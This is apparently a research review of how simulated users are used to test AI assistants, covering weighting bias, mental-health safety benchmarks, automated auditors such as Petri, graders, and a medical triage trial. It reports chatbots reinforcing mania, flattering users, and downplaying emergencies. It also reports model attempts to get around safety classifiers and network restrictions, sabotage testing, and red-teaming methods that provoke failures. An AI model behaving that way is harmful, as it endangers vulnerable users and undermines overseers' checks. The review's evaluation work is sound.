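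To correct for this, a tester could weight each opening by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. The weights are 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.125 across the simulated conversations.

In a longer conversation, the weights for the separate turns multiply. If W is the product over T turns, and the weight at every turn has a variance of at least η, then

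Var(W) ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1

The average of W² starts at 1 and grows by a factor of at least 1 + η each turn, so the variance grows geometrically with the length of the conversation. With η = 0.125, the variance is at least 2.2 after ten turns and 9.5 after twenty. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted conversations of twenty turns would be worth no more than about 95 unweighted ones. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this controllability collapse. It can happen even if the simulator has learned the old recordings perfectly. However, the bound applies only if there is a mismatch at every turn, which a new assistant might not cause if it differs from the old one only in its greeting.

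### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to use only labels fixed before the conversation began, such as the user's age or initial request. The assistant can't have influenced these, so the bias factor is exactly 1.

Another approach is to replace the fixed label with a state that the simulator updates every turn. Before each message, the simulator describes the user's current mood, mental effort and intentions, based only on the conversation so far. This also brings the factor to 1, but the tester can no longer decide in advance how the conversation will go.

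The third remedy keeps the fixed label and also gives the simulator information about the assistant it will talk to. The simulator's training input includes each assistant's system prompt, the hidden instructions that set the assistant's manner, so the simulator can learn that the same kind of user behaves differently with different assistants.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the last two remedies on conversations about buying shoes. They trained simulators on people's conversations with nine assistants and tested the simulators with four others, one of which was extremely terse. They measured how much the total number of words per user varied, as a rough substitute for the variance of W.

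| User | Words per message with the terse assistant | Negative sentiment with the terse assistant | Variance in total words, six or more turns (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Simulator with fixed label | 25.4 | 26.8% | 7.19 |
| Fixed label and assistant's prompt | 13.2 | 16.4% | 2.14 |
| Updated state | 14.1 | 18.2% | 1.44 |
| Updated state and assistant's prompt | 11.8 | 12.2% | 1.07 |

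These are large improvements, and the combined method comes very close to people. The results on WildChat are weaker. Real conversations there averaged 4.3 turns. Conversations from a simulator with a fixed summary of the whole conversation averaged 7.4, and those from a simulator with an updated state averaged 4.8. Updating the state brought the length close to that of real conversations, but it barely changed how often the simulator refined its requests step by step, which rose only from 28.7% to 30.2% of the time, compared with 48.4% for real users.

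The evidence for using only labels fixed in advance is weaker. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained a simulator on stable traits such as computer literacy, but the annotator inferred these traits from whole conversations, so the old assistant could still have influenced the labels.

### A user whose distress deepens

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant makes a manic episode worse. The persona is the man who takes lithium, and the prompt requires him to become increasingly elated and throw away his tablets by the sixth message. One assistant praises his energy and plans his nights, while another asks about his sleep and urges him to ring his doctor. He throws away his tablets in both conversations because the prompt requires it, so that outcome doesn't show whether either assistant made the episode worse.

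This test can still show what each assistant says to a man who has thrown away his medication, but not whether the assistant caused or eased his decline. It may also be unfair to the careful assistant, whose later replies respond to messages that a real user might never have sent after getting its advice.

Tennenholtz and colleagues instead fix the user's starting state in advance, along with rules for how that state changes in response to the assistant. They tried this with the four unfamiliar shoe assistants, running 500 conversations with each and counting those in which the user became frustrated.

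| Assistant | People | Label "ends frustrated" | Rules for average patience | Rules for low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The label made about three quarters of users frustrated whichever assistant they talked to, so the results showed no differences between the assistants. With the rules for average patience, the simulated frustration rates were within five points of the human ones. The low-patience results can't be checked this way, because the human figures come from ordinary shoppers. The rules also made wordy answers reduce the user's patience, so the verbose expert was bound to do badly.

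The same difficulty would arise with the lithium persona. The tester would need a rule for how much a sentence of praise encourages a man in his state, and the wrong rule would make the result wrong. Clinical research can supply some of these rules. Sabour and colleagues give each simulated therapy client a trust score between 1 and 4, which starts at 2.5 and moves by 0.25 or 0.5 after an exchange. Each of the client's memories has a trust threshold. The client will talk about poor sleep early on, but if the therapist asks too soon about a childhood rejection, the client may go quiet, change the subject or object. The trust levels come from a study of 212 real counselling sessions, in which trust often rose in small steps and less often fell in larger ones.

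*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents the user's psychology as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which of these trigger or reinforce others. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about problems, which increases isolation and, in turn, anxiety. One language model, the Observer, builds the network from a description of the patient, and another, the Actor, writes the patient's messages. The assistant's messages activate different parts of the network. Between 1% and 16% of the links start out hidden and may surface later.

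Li and colleagues trained the Actor by having the Observer reconstruct the network from each finished conversation, and rewarding conversations whose reconstruction closely matched the original. The patient descriptions came from 516 published psychotherapy cases, but the 423 conversations first used to train the Actor were simulated.

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees then interviewed SimAI and three older simulators for 15 minutes each. SimAI had the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, but scored 3.87 for staying in role consistently, below the best older simulator's 4.47. Li and colleagues also used SimAI to test three assistants with 42 simulated users at risk of psychosis. They caution that the reconstruction score measures only whether the conversation matches the network, and that the network may not capture what drives real patients. Clinicians found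 these patients believable in the interviews, but that doesn't show that a bad reply would harm a SimAI patient as much as a real one.

### Whether simulated users react as people do

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated and real users' reactions in ordinary WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A simulator wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether it disputed what the assistant had said. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6-luna, playing the user, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

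GPT-6-luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a language model judged false, GPT-6-luna disputed the endorsement 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator playing that user refuted it. Unless the persona prompt prevented this, such a simulator would be poorly suited to testing whether an assistant reinforces a user's delusion, because the simulator would often argue against the delusion.

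Other models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, so it distinguished between them, although it objected about twice as often as people did. Showing GPT-6-luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate closer to the human one, but it still didn't distinguish between challenges and endorsements. Huang notes that the assistants' challenges and endorsements were not randomly assigned and that language models did all the judging.

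In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that the assistant's conduct mattered more to people than to simulated users. They ran 2,000 simulated conversations and a parallel study with 290 people, in which an AI negotiated over a job or had a reason to mislead the user. The candidate's personality had the strongest effects in the simulated job negotiations, but with people, the AI's traits mattered most, especially whether it showed its reasoning. The study probably understates the effect of people's personalities, because 265 of the 290 counted as highly agreeable. The statistical method also gave no significance tests for individual effects.

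The largest of these studies, *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), simulated 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges. It instructed some assistants to be sycophantic, which meant putting the user's comfort first, going along with whatever the user said, and not directing them to other people or professionals. It measured how often the simulated users treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking what it thought, because people who do this are more likely to become dependent on a chatbot.

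The sycophancy instruction raised this share by only 1.0 percentage point, although it made the assistants present themselves as having a mind 15.2 points more often. Personas had much larger effects on the share. Describing the user as anxious about attachment raised it by 13.4 points on average, but by 24.0 when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did.

Yan and colleagues had no human participants, so they can't say how people would have reacted. They warn against taking the small effect as evidence that sycophantic assistants are safe, and cite Cohen and colleagues' results as a reason to think that simulations may underestimate the assistant's influence. They didn't measure distress, dependence or whether users followed bad advice. If simulated users are equally unresponsive in those respects, a flattering assistant and a careful one will leave them in much the same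 state, and testers will have to compare what the assistants say instead.

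## How safety evaluations use simulated users

Most safety tests with simulated users score what the assistant says and don't try to measure whether the user gets better or worse. Many of the recent ones are about mental health.

### From a list of risks to a reported rate

As in the lithium example, the testers choose a risk and write personas, a language model plays the user, and an automated grader scores the assistant's replies. To get a rate, the testers also decide how many personas of each kind to include and how many turns (one user message and one reply) a conversation may last. They then count the conversations that pass some threshold of harm and divide by a total. Each of these choices changes the rate. The mix of personas has the most obvious effect, but conversation length matters too. If an assistant gives a harmful reply in 5% of turns, independently of what came before, then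 40% of 10-turn conversations will contain at least one harmful reply, compared with 64% of 20-turn conversations and 79% of 30-turn conversations. Three of the evaluations below limit conversations to 10, 20 and 30 turns, so their rates would differ even if they tested the same assistant with the same users.

A comparison between assistants is less fragile, because the testers can give all of them the same personas, turn limit and criteria.

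### SIM-VAIL

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL. Each of its 30 user profiles combines a vulnerability with something the user wants from the chatbot. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. The user may want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky plan, give reassurance, become a close companion, play down symptoms or glorify an extreme state. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

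The simulator had to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure. Its instructions ruled out direct requests for help with self-harm, violence or crime, so that any harm would come from the chatbot's own behaviour. A conversation ended after 10 turns, or earlier if the simulator judged that the chatbot had failed.

A grader scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. They were also higher when users wanted to glorify their state, depend on the chatbot or get help with something risky than when they wanted reassurance. Condition and aim interacted. Users with OCD seldom got bad replies unless they sought dependence or planned something risky. Psychologically healthy users with the same six aims got significantly lower scores, so the aims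 alone don't explain the results.

Scores rose as conversations went on, and rose faster in conversations involving mania or psychosis. In some conversations the chatbot's behaviour worsened gradually, while in others it became concerning soon after the first turn and stayed that way. Some chatbots' behaviour improved again after worsening. A test that uses single messages would not detect these changes.

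Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the rise in scores to a feedback loop in which supportive replies reinforce the user's problem and the user's next message then draws a worse reply. But the simulator was designed to provoke failures, so scores would probably have risen without one. A reviewer quoted in the *Peer Review File* raised the possibility that the chatbots would keep escalating however the user responded.

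Two experiments in the final study address this, both starting from the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more. When the researchers replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. When they instead replaced the original reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average. A bad reply therefore makes later ones slightly worse. The experiments scored only the chatbot, so they can't show whether the simulated user's condition got worse.

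The reviewer also objected to the 10-turn limit, because some people exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. Another objection was that some conversations were stopped early. Weilnhammer and colleagues continued those conversations to 10 turns and found almost no difference.

SIM-VAIL gives good evidence that these failures exist and reasonable evidence about which chatbots are safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Because Claude models had played the users and done the grading, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still better than GPT-5's 3.02, although GPT-5's score came from tests with Claude models in both roles. Several of the other chatbots did well with some profiles and badly with others, so a different mix of profiles could change their order.

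The results provide very little information about failure rates among real users. Weilnhammer and colleagues write that the profiles are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". One simulated user in five is manic because mania is one of the study's five vulnerabilities. The University of Oxford, which helped lead the work, warned in its announcement that the findings do not estimate how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. The researchers call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover every way that real patients present. The term fits the kinds of failure they found, since real patients will probably run into others, but the results aren't a minimum rate, because most people who talk to a chatbot aren't trying to make it fail.

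### VERA-MH and the problem of judging realism

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Its simulator is meant to portray each persona as accurately as possible and is not instructed to provoke failures. It can end a conversation when the chatbot seems unlikely to offer anything more of use, and many simulated users left in apparent frustration. The researchers recommend running two conversations of up to 30 turns for each of 100 personas.

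This is closer to ordinary use than SIM-VAIL, but the testers still decide who the users are. Clinicians set the mix at 30% high risk, 30% medium risk, 30% low risk and 10% no risk. The researchers assigned the other characteristics, such as age, isolation and willingness to disclose, at random and independently of each other. Many of these characteristics go together in real people, so some common combinations will be too rare in the test.

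The grader answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, and rates the chatbot in five areas, including whether it notices the risk, asks about it and guides the user to human help. If the user says nothing that suggests a risk of suicide, the grader marks the conversation "not relevant", and the researchers leave it out of the percentages for that area. This could inflate the results of a chatbot that never gets a guarded user to open up, because the conversation would be left out instead of counting as a failure. The researchers publish the share they leave out, so readers can look for this.

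In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians who read a few early conversations found the simulated users highly realistic. Clinicians were less favourable in a larger check for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), where they read 90 conversations based on an earlier set of ten personas. Their median realism rating was 4 out of 5 for how the simulated users presented their problems, but only 3 for how the users communicated.

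The simulated users also departed from their instructions. The clinicians' estimate of suicide risk matched the persona in 71.6% of ratings, and 53 of the 59 mismatches were underestimates. A test designed with 30% high-risk users may therefore present the chatbot with fewer. The users' openness about their distress matched the persona in only 36.5% of ratings, close to the third that chance would produce if the three levels of openness were equally common. Users who hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest to recognise, and the chatbot's results with supposedly guarded personas may be weak evidence of how it would treat them.

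SIM-VAIL's simulated users did better in a similar check. Twenty-seven doctors rated the simulated users' messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. But these doctors saw one message and one reply at a time, while the clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study read whole conversations. Those clinicians thought repetition was the least realistic feature, and readers can't notice it from a single message. This probably explains part of the difference in results, although the simulators and the questions differed too.

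Belli and colleagues doubt whether clinicians' ratings can show that simulated users are realistic, because it's unclear what clinicians should compare the conversations with. Clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, but people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot. A simulated user who sounds like a therapy patient could get a high score even if real chatbot users don't talk that way. Belli and colleagues propose a separate study of realism, which would first have to define the term and choose suitable raters.

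The evidence for the grader is stronger. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view, and the clinicians scored 0.77 against each other. But the four language models tried as graders caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. Such misses can be hard to see in the overall rate. GPT-4o gave the worst rating 21.8% of the time, close to the clinicians' 23.9%, partly because it also gave that rating to some replies the clinicians accepted.

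VERA-MH can show that a failure exists. In about half of the clinicians' ratings, the chatbot did not ask about suicidal thoughts or immediate safety when it should have. VERA-MH can also compare chatbots, though it gives each one 20 percentages instead of a single score. It can't estimate how often real users encounter these failures.

### How hard the tester looks and what counts as harm

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated client to test language models acting as counsellors for 28 kinds of harmful behaviour. If a conversation doesn't produce a failure, the program uses the grader's comments to revise the client's approach and tries again, up to five times.

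The failure rate ranged from 52.9% for MiniMax M2.5 to 87.3% for Gemma 4 on the first attempt, and from 91.4% to 99.7% with the repeated search. Repetition alone would raise the rate a good deal, since a failure that occurs in 30% of single attempts will occur at least once in 88% of sets of six independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁶). The search is a good way to find failures, but it makes models harder to compare, because the difference between the best and the worst shrank from 34 points to 8. The final rates mostly reflect the effort spent on the search and can't be applied to real users.

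Lee and colleagues also set a low threshold for harm, counting any conversation with a severity of at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one example at that level, a client says that overdosing isn't really dangerous, and the counsellor asks what makes them feel that way but doesn't correct them. Human annotators agreed least on three kinds of failure, including this one.

How two models compare can depend on the threshold for counting a conversation as harmful. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns with six companion chatbot products, including Character.AI and Replika. Their simulated users had either suicidal thoughts or an explicit plan. Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations and five or more instances in 10.0%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 48.3%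 and 16.7%. GPT-5.5's rate was therefore almost the same as Claude Sonnet 5's by the first measure but two thirds higher by the second.

The headline rates also depend on the even split between users with only suicidal thoughts and users with plans. Grok 4.3 reached five or more instances in 65% of conversations with the first group and 100% with the second, for an average of 82.5%. If nine in ten users had only suicidal thoughts, the average would be 68.5%.

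Liao and colleagues' October test used the products' public interfaces. SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH connect to the underlying models through developer interfaces, which leave out some of the instructions and safeguards that a company adds to its product, so the October test is better evidence of how the products behave. Its broad comparison looks sound, because Character.AI and Replika reached five or more instances of harm in 77% to 93% of conversations, far more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did. Smaller differences are less certain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm, but the researchers don't report checking the grader's verdicts against human ones. The personas don't represent the products' real users, so the test can't show how often those users encounter harm.

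### Language models that play the user to provoke failures

Some simulators are built mainly to test the assistant, and imitating a user is secondary. Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced this approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which one language model wrote test questions for another and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Automated auditors extend this to whole conversations.

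Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL on Petri, an auditor of this kind. A person writes a short scenario, and the auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the assistant tries to use, such as a search. A judge model then scores the transcript. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, the auditor can also write the assistant's background instructions, write the start of its replies, and rewind a conversation to try something else. Ordinary users don't have that much control. Rewinding makes the auditor more likely to find a failure, as repeated search does in *MHSafeEval*.

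Anthropic runs about 2,300 such sessions on each model, using about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and scores the results in roughly 30 areas. In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, it uses the audit mainly to compare one model with another. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model so far by this measure. The card's evidence on how often misbehaviour occurs in real work came instead from monitoring Anthropic's internal use. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The tasks were real, but the people setting them were probably unlike the general public.

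A test that depends on how the user reacts is harder to interpret. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether a version without the usual refusals could run campaigns to influence people. The score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. This seems right, because simulated and real users respond differently to an assistant's conduct.

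Other organisations can now run the same kind of audit. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 scenarios. Some date from Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which also tried to make the conversations more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Public scenarios make it easier to compare models from different companies, but they also let developers train on the test, a risk that Belli and colleagues acknowledge for their own published personas.

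### What the grader knows about the user

The same reply can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The assistant suggests eating a little less and exercising more, which is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but not for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

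To measure this effect, the researchers collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. They recruited people with experience in healthcare or financial advice to write profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), with and without a user's profile. GPT-5's average scores were typical:

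| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

The score fell by about two points for highly vulnerable users, although the reply was the same, and rose slightly for users with low vulnerability.

To test whether users could avoid the problem by telling the assistant more, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new replies. Scores for the most vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below those from a grader without the profile. Results did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and the facts people said they were most likely to mention. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 facts out of five for health and 3.75 for finance.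 People may disclose different facts from the ones they say they would.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check the grader against experts, and it may have marked replies down whenever a profile mentioned debt or illness. The study therefore shows that the score depends on the information the grader has, but gives weaker evidence that the replies would harm anyone. The three models scored within about half a point of each other at every level, so the results barely distinguish them. The results also can't be used to estimate a rate, because the researchers chose the profiles to illustrate each level.

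A tester can easily give the grader the simulated user's persona, but this changes what the score means. If the man who takes lithium never mentions his tablets or his illness, a grader who has read his persona will mark a 4 a.m. writing schedule as dangerous, while a grader who sees only the conversation may find nothing wrong. The first score describes the risk to him, and the second is a better measure of how well the assistant used what it had been told. VERA-MH's grader sees only the conversation, so its scores may understate the danger to users who reveal little.

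### The ethical case for simulation

Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that simulation lets them test ideas that would be unethical or infeasible to test in real conversations. For example, they tested whether one harmful reply leads to more by continuing conversations in which the chatbot had just said something harmful, an experiment that would be unjustifiable with a real person with psychosis.

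Belli and colleagues think even asking people to pretend to be suicidal raises ethical questions. It would also be slow and expensive, whereas they estimate a full run of VERA-MH costs about $220 per chatbot. Reading the transcripts can also be distressing, and the clinicians who rated them for Bentley and colleagues had access to mental health support.

Leaving chatbots untested would also put people at risk. Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 1.2 million people a week express a suicidal plan or intent to ChatGPT. Without simulation, vulnerable customers would often be the first to encounter a new model's failures.

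This is a convincing reason not to experiment on people in crisis, but it doesn't make simulated users more accurate. Researchers could still compare them with real users by studying conversations that many people in distress have already had with chatbots. This would expose no one to a new risk, provided the researchers protect the users' privacy. VERA-MH's grader can already score recorded conversations from a live product. Liao and colleagues suggest using transcripts from crisis services, and Kempermann and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their chats.

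## Simulated and real users compared in health advice

Researchers can ask healthy volunteers to play patients and compare them with simulated users on a task where a wrong answer could hurt someone. In a large trial published in 2026, AI assistants did better with simulated patients than with people, and the simulated results poorly predicted which cases people would get wrong.

### A trial with 1,298 people

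*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each case.

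The 1,298 participants were adults in the UK, and each answered questions about one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. Each group gave 600 answers. Participants chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

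Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and later ran the trial again with simulated patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a language model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

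### How the simulated patients did

GPT-4o played all the simulated patients. Bean and colleagues prompted it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to assess its symptoms using the scenario and the assistant's help. It had to use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. Each conversation ended when it answered the two questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of assistant and scenario.

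The simulated patients chose the right course of action about as often as the models did alone. They also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly, which would happen only about once in 500 times if each had an even chance of being right. A tester would therefore see no mistakes in some scenarios and might conclude that the assistant handled them safely.

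Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores to see whether the simulation at least identified the harder scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients score 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people do too.

| Assistant | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
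| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for course of action are low partly because the simulated scores are nearly all 0% or 100%. If people succeeded in 40% of cases in one scenario and 60% in another, while simulated patients succeeded in 0% and 100%, the slope would be only 0.2, even though both groups did better in the second scenario. These extreme scores don't explain the slopes for naming conditions, which show no relationship. But each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

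Exam questions were no better a guide to how people performed with the models. The models answered 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%.

### Where the conversations went wrong

Getting useful advice depends on what the user tells the assistant, what the assistant suggests and what the user does with the suggestion. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination, and found problems at all three stages.

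In 16 of the 30 conversations, the person's opening message left out important information, and only seven of those people added more later. One participant with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people playing the student with the headache both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

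The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they received the whole scenario. The assistants caused some of the mistakes themselves. One focused too much on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case, and two first gave correct answers but added wrong ones as the user gave more detail.

People then failed to use much of the correct advice. The assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. In roughly half or more of the conversations where the assistant mentioned a relevant condition, the person's answer didn't include one.

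Bean and colleagues report only final scores for the simulated patients, so we can't trace their failures in the same way. The scores suggest that simulated patients made better use of correct advice than people did. If they got all their correct answers from the assistant, they must have used at least 61% of its correct suggestions, while people used at most 53%. But GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the scenario directly, so the "patient" may have relied on medical knowledge it was supposed not to have. It may also have listed more conditions than people did, which would have raised its score.

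It is less clear whether the simulated patients left out symptoms as people did. They scored well below the models alone on naming conditions, so some information was lost in the conversations. But simulated patients generally tend to reveal too much, and *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little variety as their most common problems.

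Comparing simulated patients with people may not reveal that the simulators mention medically important details too readily, because the result depends on who the people are. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) compared simulated patients with three physicians who played patients, and chose GPT-4o because it behaved most like them. But physicians know that the sudden onset of a headache matters, so a simulator that always mentions it would look realistic compared with them and much less realistic compared with the public.

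Testers can write some of the missing behaviour into the simulator. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots used in India, South Africa and Kenya. Simulated users are usually cooperative, so the researchers told theirs to play down symptoms and resist advice. Local staff compared the personas with samples of past conversations. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, then backed down when the user made light of them. In one conversation, a child with an ear infection had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, and the chatbot agreed that the mother could wait until morning to take the child to a clinic.

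That is a failure worth fixing before anyone gets hurt, but Mittal and colleagues don't compare the chatbots' results with simulated and real users.

### Older models and pretend patients

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its three assistants are far behind the models of late 2026. Newer ones may ask better questions and explain more clearly, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with real people and 2026 models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of newer assistants on four cases that open with incomplete, misspelled messages. Physicians wrote the cases, so the test can show whether an assistant asks the right questions, but not what people would do with its advice.

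The closest thing to a repeat is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. These four were 27.6% more accurate on average, judged by whether their top five suggestions included the diagnosis that participants said they had received from a clinician.

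An assistant can therefore make up for some of what people leave out. A simulated patient who volunteers every symptom would hide this advantage, just as simulated customers who give their details early make customer service look easier. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnosis rather than the user's own conclusion, so their result doesn't show whether people now make better use of correct advice.

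The participants in Bean and colleagues' trial were also pretending to be patients. They weren't in pain or afraid, and a frightened person might describe symptoms differently or follow advice more readily. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), an analysis of conversations from the trial, notes that the lower stakes may have muted people's emotional responses. Real patients might therefore differ from both the participants and the simulated patients. The trial also tested only one simulator with one prompt, and a better simulator might have come closer to the human results.

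More than half of the people using a model in this trial chose the wrong course of action. Because failure was so common, a few hundred conversations were enough to show that the simulation was too optimistic. That would be too few to check a simulation of a harm that occurs once in thousands of conversations.

### Looking real and predicting outcomes

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator with separate settings for the medical facts and for the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style. When fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones, they were right only 55% of the time.

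Matos and colleagues tested how well four language models judged urgency, using five personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. The patient's communication style could significantly change the result, which is a good reason not to test only with articulate, cooperative patients. But the patients were simulated, so the test doesn't show that real patients would get the same results.

If half the conversations in such a test are simulated, the accuracy of the best possible judge is

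accuracy = ½ + d/2

where d is the largest difference between real and simulated conversations in the probability of any event that the transcript records. If the best possible judge were right 55% of the time, d would be 0.1, and no error visible in the transcript could be more than 10 percentage points more common with one group than with the other. But human readers are not the best possible judges. If their 55% is more than luck, it means that d is at least 0.1, and it could be much larger.

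Suppose 90% of simulated patients with the dangerous headache say that it came on suddenly, but only half of real ones do. Given equal numbers of each, someone who knew this could label the patients who mention it as simulated and the rest as real, and be right 70% of the time. An ordinary reader would have no reason to suspect that such a patient was simulated. Yet an assistant that relies on the patient to mention the sudden onset would miss the danger in 50% of real cases, compared with 10% of simulated ones.

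Readers can also miss differences that are easy to measure. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), participants recognised simulated patients' replies less often than they would have by guessing, even though those replies were more formal than the human ones and varied less in emotion.

Even if simulated users' transcripts matched those of real users perfectly, they would not show what happens afterwards. Two people could have the same conversation with an assistant, and one could then call an ambulance while the other goes to bed. In Bean and colleagues' trial, much of the failure came from what people concluded after reading the assistant's suggestions.

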